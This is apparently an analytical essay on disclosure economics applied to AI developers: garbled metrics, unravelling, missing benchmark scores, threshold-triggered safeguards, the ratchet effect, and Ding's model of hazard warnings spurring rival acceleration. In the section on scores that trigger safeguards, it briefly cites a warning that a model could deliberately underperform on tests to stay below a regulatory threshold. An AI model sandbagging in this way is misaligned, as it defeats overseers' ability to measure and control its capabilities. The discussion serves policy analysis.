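The paper presents Lemma 3 as showing that more information initially increases welfare, but the lemma proves only that welfare's rate of change, starting from concealment, is not negative. With smooth costs, that rate is exactly zero. Both labels carry the same price when Y is pure noise, and a tiny increase in ε raises one price and lowers the other by amounts that cancel on average. Welfare can then rise or fall.

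In the archive example, with an index worth $1.51 million and ε = 0.1, the agency gains $5,100 compared with concealment and the developer loses $7,600. The agency now charges different prices, but at that level of noise no more archives get indexed than before. The developer does better than under concealment only if ε is between about 0.66 and 0.94. It can't improve its position gradually by starting with a vague hint, because a vague hint leaves it worse off than silence.

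### Ride prices in Boston

Wang and colleagues applied the theory to real cost distributions, using public data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston collected over one week at the end of November 2018. They imagined a rival company trying to win drivers away from Lyft. The company is the evaluator and the driver is the evaluated party. The driver's cost of switching for a given ride is the price Lyft offers, which the driver gives up. The researchers approximated this with the price in the data.

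The metric is the length of the ride. Its correlation with the price is about 0.36, so it helps predict the price but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The researchers set the value of winning a driver for one ride at 150, which is 1.5 times the highest price in their analysis.

In this set-up, the driver gains if the company knows the distance, because distance predicts the price loosely enough to leave the driver some surplus. For the full distance, the researchers assumed that the company's offer changes linearly with distance, so the result might differ with a more flexible pricing formula.

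They then replaced the exact distance with a yes-or-no metric for whether the ride is shorter than a threshold. The driver prefers to conceal this metric when the threshold is very low, because it then identifies the shortest rides, which are generally the cheapest. The driver prefers to reveal it when the threshold is very high. Both results match the two theorems on threshold metrics. For some thresholds, the driver does better with the yes-or-no metric than with the exact distance.

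The paper reports that at some thresholds in between, the driver does best by adding noise, second best by revealing and worst by concealing. The ranking is the same for the $1 million index, where noise replaces a clear metric and the evaluator loses as a result. The Boston results illustrate that noise can benefit the evaluated party, but they are poor evidence for the case in which both sides gain.

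A second scenario used Lyft's surge multiplier, the factor by which it raises prices when demand is high. Here Uber already had a simple pricing model based on its own data and was deciding how much extra to offer. The driver again gained by revealing the metric, and at one or more thresholds gained even more by garbling it. The researchers found no threshold at which the driver would conceal it.

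The researchers calculated what a driver would prefer if drivers and companies behaved as the model assumes; no actual driver made a choice in the study. They present the results as a demonstration of method, not a description of real platforms. Ride companies also know that distance matters, so in the study distance only stands in for a metric they might have missed.

For AI developers, the study supports little more than the claim that the model's pattern can appear in messy data. It contains no benchmark scores, and no outsider has comparable data on what individual jobs cost an AI company. Each driver is also one of thousands dealing with a company that sets the price, whereas a leading AI developer may have more bargaining power than its customers. The study doesn't examine whether developers add noise to their metrics, or whether they would do so honestly.

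### Honest noise and flattering results

A biased report may look as imprecise as a garbled one, but its errors tend to favor the developer.

Warner calculated how honest noise affects a survey. Each answer is less useful, so the survey needs more of them. If the population is evenly split and each answer is true with probability 0.75, as in the coin-toss report, an interviewer needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful answers. But the estimate is still right on average, and it gets more precise as the sample grows.

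Lies bias a survey, and surveying more people doesn't remove the bias. If half the population belongs to group A, but one in ten of them claims to belong to group B, a direct survey will put group A at 45% on average. In a survey of 1,000 people, a randomised method in which the pointer lands on A with probability 0.7 has a mean squared error (the average squared error) only 57% as large as the direct survey's, provided that people answer it truthfully.

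A developer has a strong incentive to cheat when adding noise. In the example of the $1 million index, if the agency sets its prices in the belief that the developer adds noise honestly, the developer can label every archive "costly" and earn an average of $256,000, nearly four times what it would earn by adding noise honestly. The agency then gains about $411,000, less than the $500,000 it would have had without any metric.

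The agency could catch this by counting the labels, because half should be "free". A developer that reversed every label would pass the count and still earn $211,000, but it would have to turn down essentially every archive labelled "free", when with honest labels it would accept 87% of them. An agency that buys often could notice this, but one that buys only once would need someone else to hold the true results and add the noise. Wang and colleagues mention a third party that adds the noise and then shares out the gains so that neither side is worse off, though they present it as a policy option, not as a guard against cheating.

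A developer can also be imprecise without using chance, by rounding a score or giving only a range. Such a report is a garbling in Blackwell's sense if the developer fixed the ranges beforehand. A related result on pricing suggests that such partial disclosure can be valuable. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019), customers can prove to a monopolist how much they value a product. If they can only prove the exact value or stay silent, none of them ends up better off than in a market without personalised prices. They can end up better off if they can also disclose part of what they know.

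As with noise, it matters whether the developer chooses a range before or after it sees the score. If it decides in advance to report scores in bands of ten points, it reports both 61% and 68% as "60% to 70%". If it waits for the score, it can report 68% as "nearly 70%" and 61% as "60% to 70%". Readers usually can't tell whether a developer chose a description such as "moderate" or "comparable to earlier models" before or after it saw the number.

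## What does a missing score tell an evaluator?

In the games so far, the evaluator doesn't know that a concealed metric exists. But most benchmarks are public. If a developer launches a model with scores on nine well-known benchmarks and leaves out a tenth, anyone who follows the field can see the gap. Economists worked out in the early 1980s what a rational reader should conclude from such a gap, and in the simplest case the developer gains nothing by leaving the score out.

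### How silence unravels

Suppose scores on a benchmark run from 0 to 100, and evaluators consider every score equally likely before a release. The developer knows its model's score and can publish the true number or say nothing. It wants evaluators to think as highly of the model as possible. An evaluator that sees no score has to estimate the average score of the developers that stay silent.

If every developer stayed silent, evaluators would estimate each missing score at 50. But then every developer with a score above 50 would do better to publish. Once they do, only scores from 0 to 50 remain hidden, and evaluators lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after three more rounds it is below 1. This stops only when evaluators treat a missing score as a zero.

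Economists call this unravelling. The rounds are steps in reasoning, so no time has to pass between them. A developer that can follow the argument publishes at once, unless its score is zero, in which case it does equally well by staying silent.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't say how many it holds, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since even a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. If a developer reports "over 60%", a reader who reasons this way will credit it with only 60%.

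In Grossman's model, the buyer's suspicion alone makes the seller disclose. The seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so faces no pressure from competition or reputation. Grossman wanted to know whether the law should require sellers to disclose or merely forbid them to lie, and in this model a ban on lying is enough. The model assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check what the seller says, and that they know the seller has the information.

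Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He explicitly assumed that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a developer ran thirty comparable tests and its launch announcement has room for ten results. A reader must know that there were thirty tests to apply this rule and assume that the other twenty results were no better than the weakest of the ten.

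In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that one interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and what that party wants. If the decision maker doesn't think strategically or isn't well informed, adding competing parties doesn't generally bring out all the information, although it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

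### When publishing has a cost

Unravelling stops early if publishing has a downside for the developer, such as paying someone to verify the result or being harmed when rivals learn from it. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out the standard model, which goes back to work by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983.

Suppose publishing is as bad for the developer as a 10-point drop in the evaluator's estimate. Let T be the score at which the developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing gives it T − 10. Staying silent gives it the average of the hidden scores, which run from 0 to T, so that average is T/2. The two are equal when T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20.

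Developers therefore withhold scores below 20, and evaluators treat a missing score as a 10. A developer with a 15 would be left with 5 if it published, so it withholds the score and gets 10. A developer with a 25 publishes and is left with 15. When all scores are equally likely, the threshold is twice the cost of publishing. If that cost is 50 points or more, nobody publishes, because even a perfect score would leave a developer with at most 50, which is what evaluators assume when nobody publishes.

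Smith points out that these costs are a pure loss to the developer. Evaluators who reason correctly are right on average, so their estimates average 50 over all possible scores, however much the developer discloses. In this example, the developer publishes four times in five at a cost of 10, so it loses 8 points on average. It would do better to promise never to publish, but it would be tempted to break that promise as soon as it got a good score.

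### When the developer may not have run the test

Developers leave out many scores even when publishing them would not obviously hurt their business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

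Suppose a developer has run a benchmark only half the time, and publishing is free. Evaluators who see no score are now looking at a mixture of two groups. Half of all developers never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The others ran it and got less than the threshold T, which happens with probability T/100, and their scores average T/2. The average over everyone who is silent is therefore

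(½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × T/100).

A developer with a score of exactly T must be indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so this average has to equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Developers therefore hide scores below about 41, and evaluators treat a missing score as about 41. A developer that scored 30, for example, looks the same to evaluators as one that never ran the test.

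The threshold depends heavily on p, the probability evaluators assign to the developer having skipped the test. The same calculation gives a threshold of 100√p/(1 + √p), and a fraction 1 − √p of the silent developers are hiding a result.

| Chance that the developer never ran the test | Scores that stay hidden | Silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 68% |
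| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 49 | 5% |

If there is even a 1% chance that no result exists, a developer with a score of 8 can benefit from withholding it. But the threshold for publishing never rises above the average score of 50, so a developer with an above-average result always publishes it.

Developers that really didn't run the test are underrated as a result. When p, the chance that a developer didn't run the test, is 50%, evaluators credit them with 41.4 points, although their models are as good on average as anyone else's. Developers that did run the test are credited with 58.6 on average, because they can publish a good score and hide a bad one. This gives developers a reason to run tests, provided that a test costs less than the extra 17 points or so are worth to them. An evaluator can also learn a lot from proof that a test took place, such as an invoice from a testing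 contractor, even if the proof doesn't include the score, because p then falls to zero and unravelling resumes.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in the laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, senders should show every number above 1, and receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1. If a receiver learned nothing from silence, they would guess 3, and a sender with a 1 or a 2 would earn more by saying nothing.

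Senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. The researchers also asked the players what they believed, and found that many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more lenient guesses withheld more because they correctly expected to benefit.

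A developer can hide low scores if some evaluators ignore silence, even when disclosure is free and everyone knows the developer has run the test. In the earlier example, scores range from 0 to 100, and the developer stays silent below some score T. If half of all evaluators assume a missing score is 50, while the other half correctly assume T/2, the developer is indifferent between disclosing and hiding when T = ½ × 50 + ½ × T/2. This gives a T of about 33, so a third of all scores stay hidden.

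In the experiment, repeated feedback corrected overly generous guesses about missing scores. Such feedback is scarce in AI, where a buyer may never find out what a missing score was. A specialist who compares every release with later outside results gets more of it.

Restaurants provide a well-studied test outside the laboratory. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to disclose them. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) compared those choices with the inspection results. Under full unravelling, nearly every restaurant above the lowest grade would have disclosed, but only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as the theory predicts.

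The exception was among restaurants with an A, where the cleaner ones were less likely to disclose their grade than those that had only just earned it. After considering other explanations, Bederson and colleagues concluded that a mixture of signalling and countersignalling fits best. Countersignalling means leaving out a favourable signal because one's quality is apparent from other evidence. A middling restaurant needs to display its A to show that it isn't bad, but a restaurant with an excellent reputation doesn't, and may look insecure if it does. Diners who assumed the worst about every missing grade would have been wrong about some of the cleanest restaurants in the county.

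Other industries fall in between. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found that before US law required nutrition labels, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most fattier dressings did not, so a shopper would have been right to take a missing label as a sign of a fattier dressing. Film audiences seem less careful. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that films withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office and tended to disappoint fans. Some of that difference may have other causes, because studios choose which films to withhold, but it is what we would expect if some viewers didn't take the lack of reviews as a warning.

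### Why the two theories disagree

The theory of unravelling predicts that developers will disclose nearly every result. Wang and colleagues' game-theoretic model, which starts from different assumptions, predicts that a developer will reveal some metrics and permanently conceal others.

| | Unravelling | Wang and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator knows the metric exists | Always | Only if the developer reveals it |
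| Developer decides | After seeing the result | Before seeing the result |
| Metric shows | How good the product is | How much the job will cost |
| Evaluator reads silence as | A low score | Nothing at all |
| Developer reveals | Almost everything | Metrics that single out the costliest jobs |

Wang and colleagues themselves contrast their evaluator with the buyer in Milgrom and Roberts's older theory. That buyer doesn't know the score but has an idea of which scores are likely, and can revise that idea when the seller keeps quiet. The evaluator has no such expectation to revise.

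The unravelling would stop if evaluators didn't know about the metric. It would also stop if they did know, but the developer had to decide before the test whether to publish. Its silence would then be unrelated to the score, so evaluators would keep their estimate at 50. Their estimate would also average 50 if the developer published, so any small drawback to publishing would lead it to conceal the score.

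Now suppose the developer can see the result before deciding whether to publish it, but evaluators have never heard of the test and assume a score of 50 unless told otherwise. The developer publishes only scores above 50, which average 75, and evaluators assume 50 for the rest. Their estimates therefore average 62.5, which is 12.5 points above the models' true average. As in the archive example, withholding low scores stops working once evaluators have seen the test and expect it in the next release.

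The comparison suggests a defence for an evaluator that can't name the test it is missing. It can ask the developer to list every test it ran and to certify that the list is complete. Leaving out a test would then be a lie rather than silence, and both theories assume that the developer can't lie. In practice, the defence depends on how well the evaluator can detect an incomplete list, which Milgrom assumes the buyer can do.

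### Reading a gap in an AI release

A missing score is most damaging when the benchmark is famous, cheap to run and standard among competitors, because evaluators can then be almost certain that the developer has the result. This situation corresponds to the top row of the table of probabilities, where nine in ten silent developers are hiding something. The evidence of concealment is even stronger if the same developer published its previous model's score on that benchmark.

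A missing score can have several innocent explanations, each of which leads to a different prediction. The benchmark may be saturated, with all the leading models scoring so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Suppose that every recent model scores between 95 and 99, with each value equally likely. Even a 99 is only 2 points above the average, so if publishing is worthwhile only when it raises readers' estimate of a score by more than 2 points, no one will publish. Readers lose little, since they can still infer that a missing score is at least 95. But saturation explains an omission only if the developer's own model is near the top. A company whose last model scored 60% can't use it as an excuse, even if its rivals have all moved on to harder tests.

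If a test is expensive to run, for example because experts have to grade long pieces of work by hand, many developers will skip it, and an evaluator learns little from a missing score. That is Dye's case with a high p. If the test is cheap to run but publishing the result has serious drawbacks, the developer probably has the score, and Verrecchia's threshold applies. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer ran the test before asking why it didn't publish. If the model and the benchmark's tasks are open to the public, the evaluator can avoid both questions by running the test itself, so a developer that withholds the score only delays its release.

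Outsiders find it harder to judge whether security justifies withholding a score. Detailed results on a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons could show an attacker where it is most useful, and publishing the test questions could spoil the test. These risks seldom prevent a developer from showing the results to a government in confidence, so a regulator has more reason than a newspaper reader to be suspicious of a refusal. They also break the simple threshold rule, which assumes that publishing has the same downside for the developer whatever the score. If publication becomes more dangerous as the score rises, the developer may withhold its highest results, and a reader who assumes that a missing score means a weak model will underestimate the most dangerous models.

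The developer's standing also matters if AI companies behave somewhat like Arizona restaurants. A market leader may omit an easy benchmark because it assumes nobody doubts its model could pass, but a newcomer can't count on that. Smith adds that company managers disclose bad news more often than these disclosure models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. A release that includes some poor scores gives evaluators a reason to be less suspicious of the missing ones, although a developer could publish a few harmless poor scores to allay suspicion.

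This reasoning doesn't apply to an internal benchmark unknown outside the company, because readers can't notice that its score is missing. Rivals can sometimes supply the missing information, as Milgrom and Roberts's result on opposed interests suggests. A competitor with a strong result on an obscure test has good reason to publicise the test and point out who hasn't reported a score. But it can't do this for a test that exists only inside another company. And if a result would worry regulators about every leading model, the rivals' interests are no longer opposed, and none of them gains by publicising it.

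## Why would a developer hide how strong its model is?

A developer may leave a high score out of its published results if some of the buyers, regulators and rivals who read them would respond by restricting the model, raising their demands or racing to catch up. The disclosure games so far assume instead that a developer wants evaluators to think highly of its model, so readers can infer that a missing score is low.

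### Scores that trigger safeguards

Some companies and governments set duties that apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a critical threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how a law could also use thresholds, for example on benchmarks that test how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can use benchmark results to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and therefore carry extra duties.

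A developer can earn less from a higher score if safeguards become mandatory at a sharp threshold. Suppose each point on a test brings in $1 million of sales, and a score of 50 or more obliges the developer to adopt safeguards that cost $20 million. A model that scores 49 earns $49 million, but one that scores 50 earns only $30 million, and a model would have to score 70 to earn more than one that scores 49. A developer whose model really scores 60 would therefore earn $9 million more if everyone believed the score was 49. This incentive disappears if the duties grow gradually, so that each extra point adds less than $1 million to the cost of safeguards.

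Some of that cost is lost business. Developers screen requests with programs called classifiers, which block risky requests but also some harmless ones. Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such errors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A month later, it accepted the same kind of error in cybersecurity, warning in the *System Card* (2026) it published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses out of caution.

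Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) suggest in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the EU's extra duties could counter the incentive to oversell benchmark results. This effect is limited because the EU's AI Act also classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a modest score alone doesn't exempt the developer of a very large model. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model could also deliberately underperform in tests to stay below a threshold.

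Two models from April 2026 show that a capability triggers a formal response only if the developer has set a threshold for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack called TLO in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated the model "High" under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts but triggered no formal protocol, because Anthropic had no threshold for hacking ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the two cases to argue for a common threshold. Anthropic still restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI did, by not offering it to the general public, so the lack of a formal trigger did not mean that it ignored the result.

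A low score near a threshold can also be accurate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says that model is weaker at hacking than Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic chose not to train it on cybersecurity tasks. A developer that expects strong hacking results to bring restrictions can therefore build a model that is weaker at hacking and report its score honestly.

### Precaution near a threshold

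Several developers have adopted safeguards without insisting on firm evidence first, which they would not have done if they cared only about avoiding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent were highly capable, but treated them as such and activated the matching safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant thresholds. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

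More recent models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company gave it the expanded biological safeguards already used for Fable 5, and temporarily widened the safety margin against attempts to get around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also treats its smaller model Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

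Even a purely self-interested developer has reason to be cautious, because tests near a threshold are noisy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes enhanced safeguards for any model that completes TLO at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. A developer that wrongly concluded from those failures that its model was below the threshold could face an accident and be blamed for it. A developer that announces strong safeguards also tells customers that its model is powerful.

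The evidence is weaker at the higher threshold, where the developer's judgment matters more. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but described that decision as uncertain. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the decision rests mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. Outsiders can't easily rerun tests like these.

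Anthropic also writes and revises the thresholds itself. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs these decisions, a voluntary framework, and issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research among the policy's changes. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but it has less need to understate a model's score if it can move the threshold instead.

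### When a good result raises the next target

A strong result can also hurt a developer later, through what economists call the ratchet effect. In the classic example, which Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Soviet planners raised a factory's target for later years if it met or exceeded the current one, which gave the manager less reason to work hard now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs the reward for doing better today against the higher targets that will follow.

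The problem arises because the principal can't commit to ignoring what it learns. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that this inability to commit is common in private dealings too, since contracts are costly to write and contingencies are hard to foresee. Contracts therefore have to leave someone with discretion, which that person can use to exploit what others have revealed.

Suppose the agency from the first archive example has one archive to index this year and another next year, each worth $10 million. Indexing each archive costs the developer the same amount, which is equally likely to be $4 million or $8 million. If there were only one archive, the agency would offer $4 million and a low-cost developer would accept.

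With two archives, a low-cost developer that accepts $4 million this year reveals its costs, so the agency will offer $4 million again next year and the developer will make no profit in either year. If the developer refuses, and the agency takes this as proof of high costs, next year's offer will be $8 million and the developer will make a $4 million profit. But the agency can work this out, so it doesn't treat a refusal as proof. If both years matter equally, a low-cost developer accepts any first-year offer below $8 million at most half the time. At least half of the cheap archives then go unread for a year because the developer wants to look more expensive than it is. The agency could avoid this if it could credibly promise to pay $4 million in both years, whatever happened in the first.

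If an AI developer shows a regulator that it can build a safety filter in a week, the regulator may allow only a week for the next one. A corporate customer that sees how little human correction a job needed may ask for a lower price when it renews the contract.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that competition nearly eliminated ratchet effects, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. The effects were otherwise substantial in its experiment, where firms could respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. A leading AI developer has many customers and can walk away from one that demands too much, so the ratchet effect is probably weak in ordinary sales, but the developer can't walk away from a regulator.

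But a regulator usually deals with several developers, which can deter it from breaking its promises to any one of them. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies a principal that contracts with many agents at once. If the principal breaks its promises to agents who have revealed their private information, all future agents stop revealing theirs, and fear of this can keep the principal honest. Similarly, a regulator that punished the first developer to volunteer a worrying result would teach the others to withhold theirs. None of these studies involves AI companies, however, so the ratchet effect is a plausible but undocumented motive for them.

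### When a warning speeds up a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the economist Haotian Ding (2026) considers a developer that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model, such as an ability to break into widely used software. If the developer publishes a warning, defenders can fix the software, but a rival may conclude that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research.

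Only the developer knows whether its tests have found a hazard, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and what a report would cost to prepare, including independent checking and the removal of sensitive details. A developer can issue a warning only if it has found a hazard. The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no direct information about the developer's progress. The developer's rival sees either a warning or silence, then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up (Ding calls speeding up "pursuit").

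In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of projects turn up a hazard. Of these, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the others. All payoffs are in arbitrary units. If the developer is advanced, the rival gains 10 from accelerating, because there is still a lead to contest. Otherwise it gains nothing. In both cases, accelerating also reduces the rival's payoff by 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is confirmed, since rushing could help cause an accident that would harm the rival too. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks the developer is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

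The developer gains R from reporting, which includes the benefit of a lower accident risk and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The burden of reporting is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, the developer loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced developer's lead is more valuable. So if a warning makes the rival accelerate with probability x, an advanced developer reports when its burden is below R − 3x, and a less advanced one when its burden is below R − x.

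Suppose R is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, both kinds of developer would report equally often, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones. The rival would then want to respond. If it always responded, advanced developers would report only at costs below 1 and the others at costs below 3. Advanced developers would then send only 44% of warnings, and responding would not be worthwhile. The rival therefore responds some of the time, at the rate that makes exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers:

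0.7(R − 3x) ÷ [0.7(R − 3x) + 0.3(R − x)] = 0.6.

This simplifies to x = R/6.6, or about 61% when R is 4. Among developers that have found a hazard, 18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the others. If preparing the report costs 3, for example, a less advanced developer warns the public but an advanced one with the same evidence does not.

An advanced developer can hide a true finding well by staying silent here, because most silent developers have found nothing, much as some in Dye's model never ran the test. The rival initially thinks there is a 22% chance that the developer is advanced, and silence lowers that estimate only to about 20%.

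The result depends on the rival believing that it can catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, so the advanced developer would have a reason to advertise it. In Ding's model, the rival must also find it worthwhile to speed up after learning of a randomly chosen confirmed hazard. If dangerous findings were only weakly related to progress, the confirmed risk would outweigh the competitive threat, and a warning would never lead the rival to speed up.

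### Paying developers to warn

A government might respond to this silence by rewarding developers that report hazards, which raises R. In the model, the reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one.

Ding assumes that a warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, and that pursuing a confirmed hazard raises it by 4 points. An accident would harm both companies, so the developer's own interest in avoiding one gives it an R of 0.75 without any subsidy. The table compares several subsidies, and the last row adds a confidential way to report. The reporting rates cover only developers that have found a hazard, while the last column averages over all projects.

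| Return to reporting (R) | Subsidy included | Advanced developers that report | Other developers that report | Public warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 3.25 | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

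A larger subsidy (R) brings in more warnings from both kinds of developer. If the rival didn't change its behaviour, warnings from advanced developers would increase proportionally more, taking their share above 60%. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which deters enough advanced developers to bring their share back to 60%. As long as the rival's response to a warning remains uncertain, doubling R doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that the rival accelerates after each one, so it accelerates four times as often.

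An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and how advanced their senders were would see no change in either. If acceleration costs some potential rivals more than others, the advanced share rises with the subsidy, but by less than it would if those rivals didn't respond.

Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model. The developer pays to prepare the report and may provoke a rival, and its only benefit is protection from the accident, so it warns only if that protection outweighs the added danger from pursuit. With a subsidy, the developer may report for the money even when the warning raises the risk. In the example, a subsidy of 1.725 reduces accident risk the most, and once R exceeds 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good. The best subsidy can be zero if developers already have a large enough stake in avoiding accidents.

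When R is 1 or less, as it is without a subsidy, the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody reports anything. Each developer keeps quiet because the rival would take any warning as a sign of an advanced project. Ding considers this outcome less plausible, since a less advanced developer has more to gain from reporting, and the rival should realise that.

### Telling defenders in confidence

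Ding then lets the developer report to defenders through a channel that the rival can't see. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the return to reporting is 3.75 instead of 4. The chance that a public warning triggers pursuit falls from 61% to 8%.

The drop is so large because advanced developers can now report confidentially instead. A public warning raises their payoff by only 0.25 over a confidential report, and pursuit would lower it by 3, so they will go public only if the chance of pursuit is no more than 0.25/3, or about 8%. If the rival responded more often than that, every advanced developer would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and the rival would have no reason to respond to them. About a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel,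 and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without it.

Ding chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data on AI companies. The confidential channel must not leak, and the public one must stay open beside it. If confidential reporting were the only option and reached few defenders, public warnings might be safer despite the pursuit they cause. If a rule made developers publish every finding, 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would always accelerate.

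### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's main example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April. The company disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software.

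Anthropic shared information both publicly and confidentially. It privately told software maintainers about individual flaws and discussed the model's abilities with US officials. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let others check that Anthropic already had the details when it published the hash. Google, a competitor, was one of the launch partners, so rivals were not entirely excluded from the confidential information.

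Anthropic also published a lot about its progress in the announcement, which a company trying to hide its strength from competitors would hardly have done. It gave benchmark results and wrote that the model had the highest scores of any yet developed on a variety of coding tasks. Even without the benchmarks, a rival could have learned a good deal from the hazard, because the danger came from general improvements and not from special training in hacking, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old.

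OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In an interview quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs a direct competitor, so he had reason to play down the warning. But the incentive he described exists, because a warning about a powerful model also advertises it, and Anthropic planned to charge participants once they had used up their free credits.

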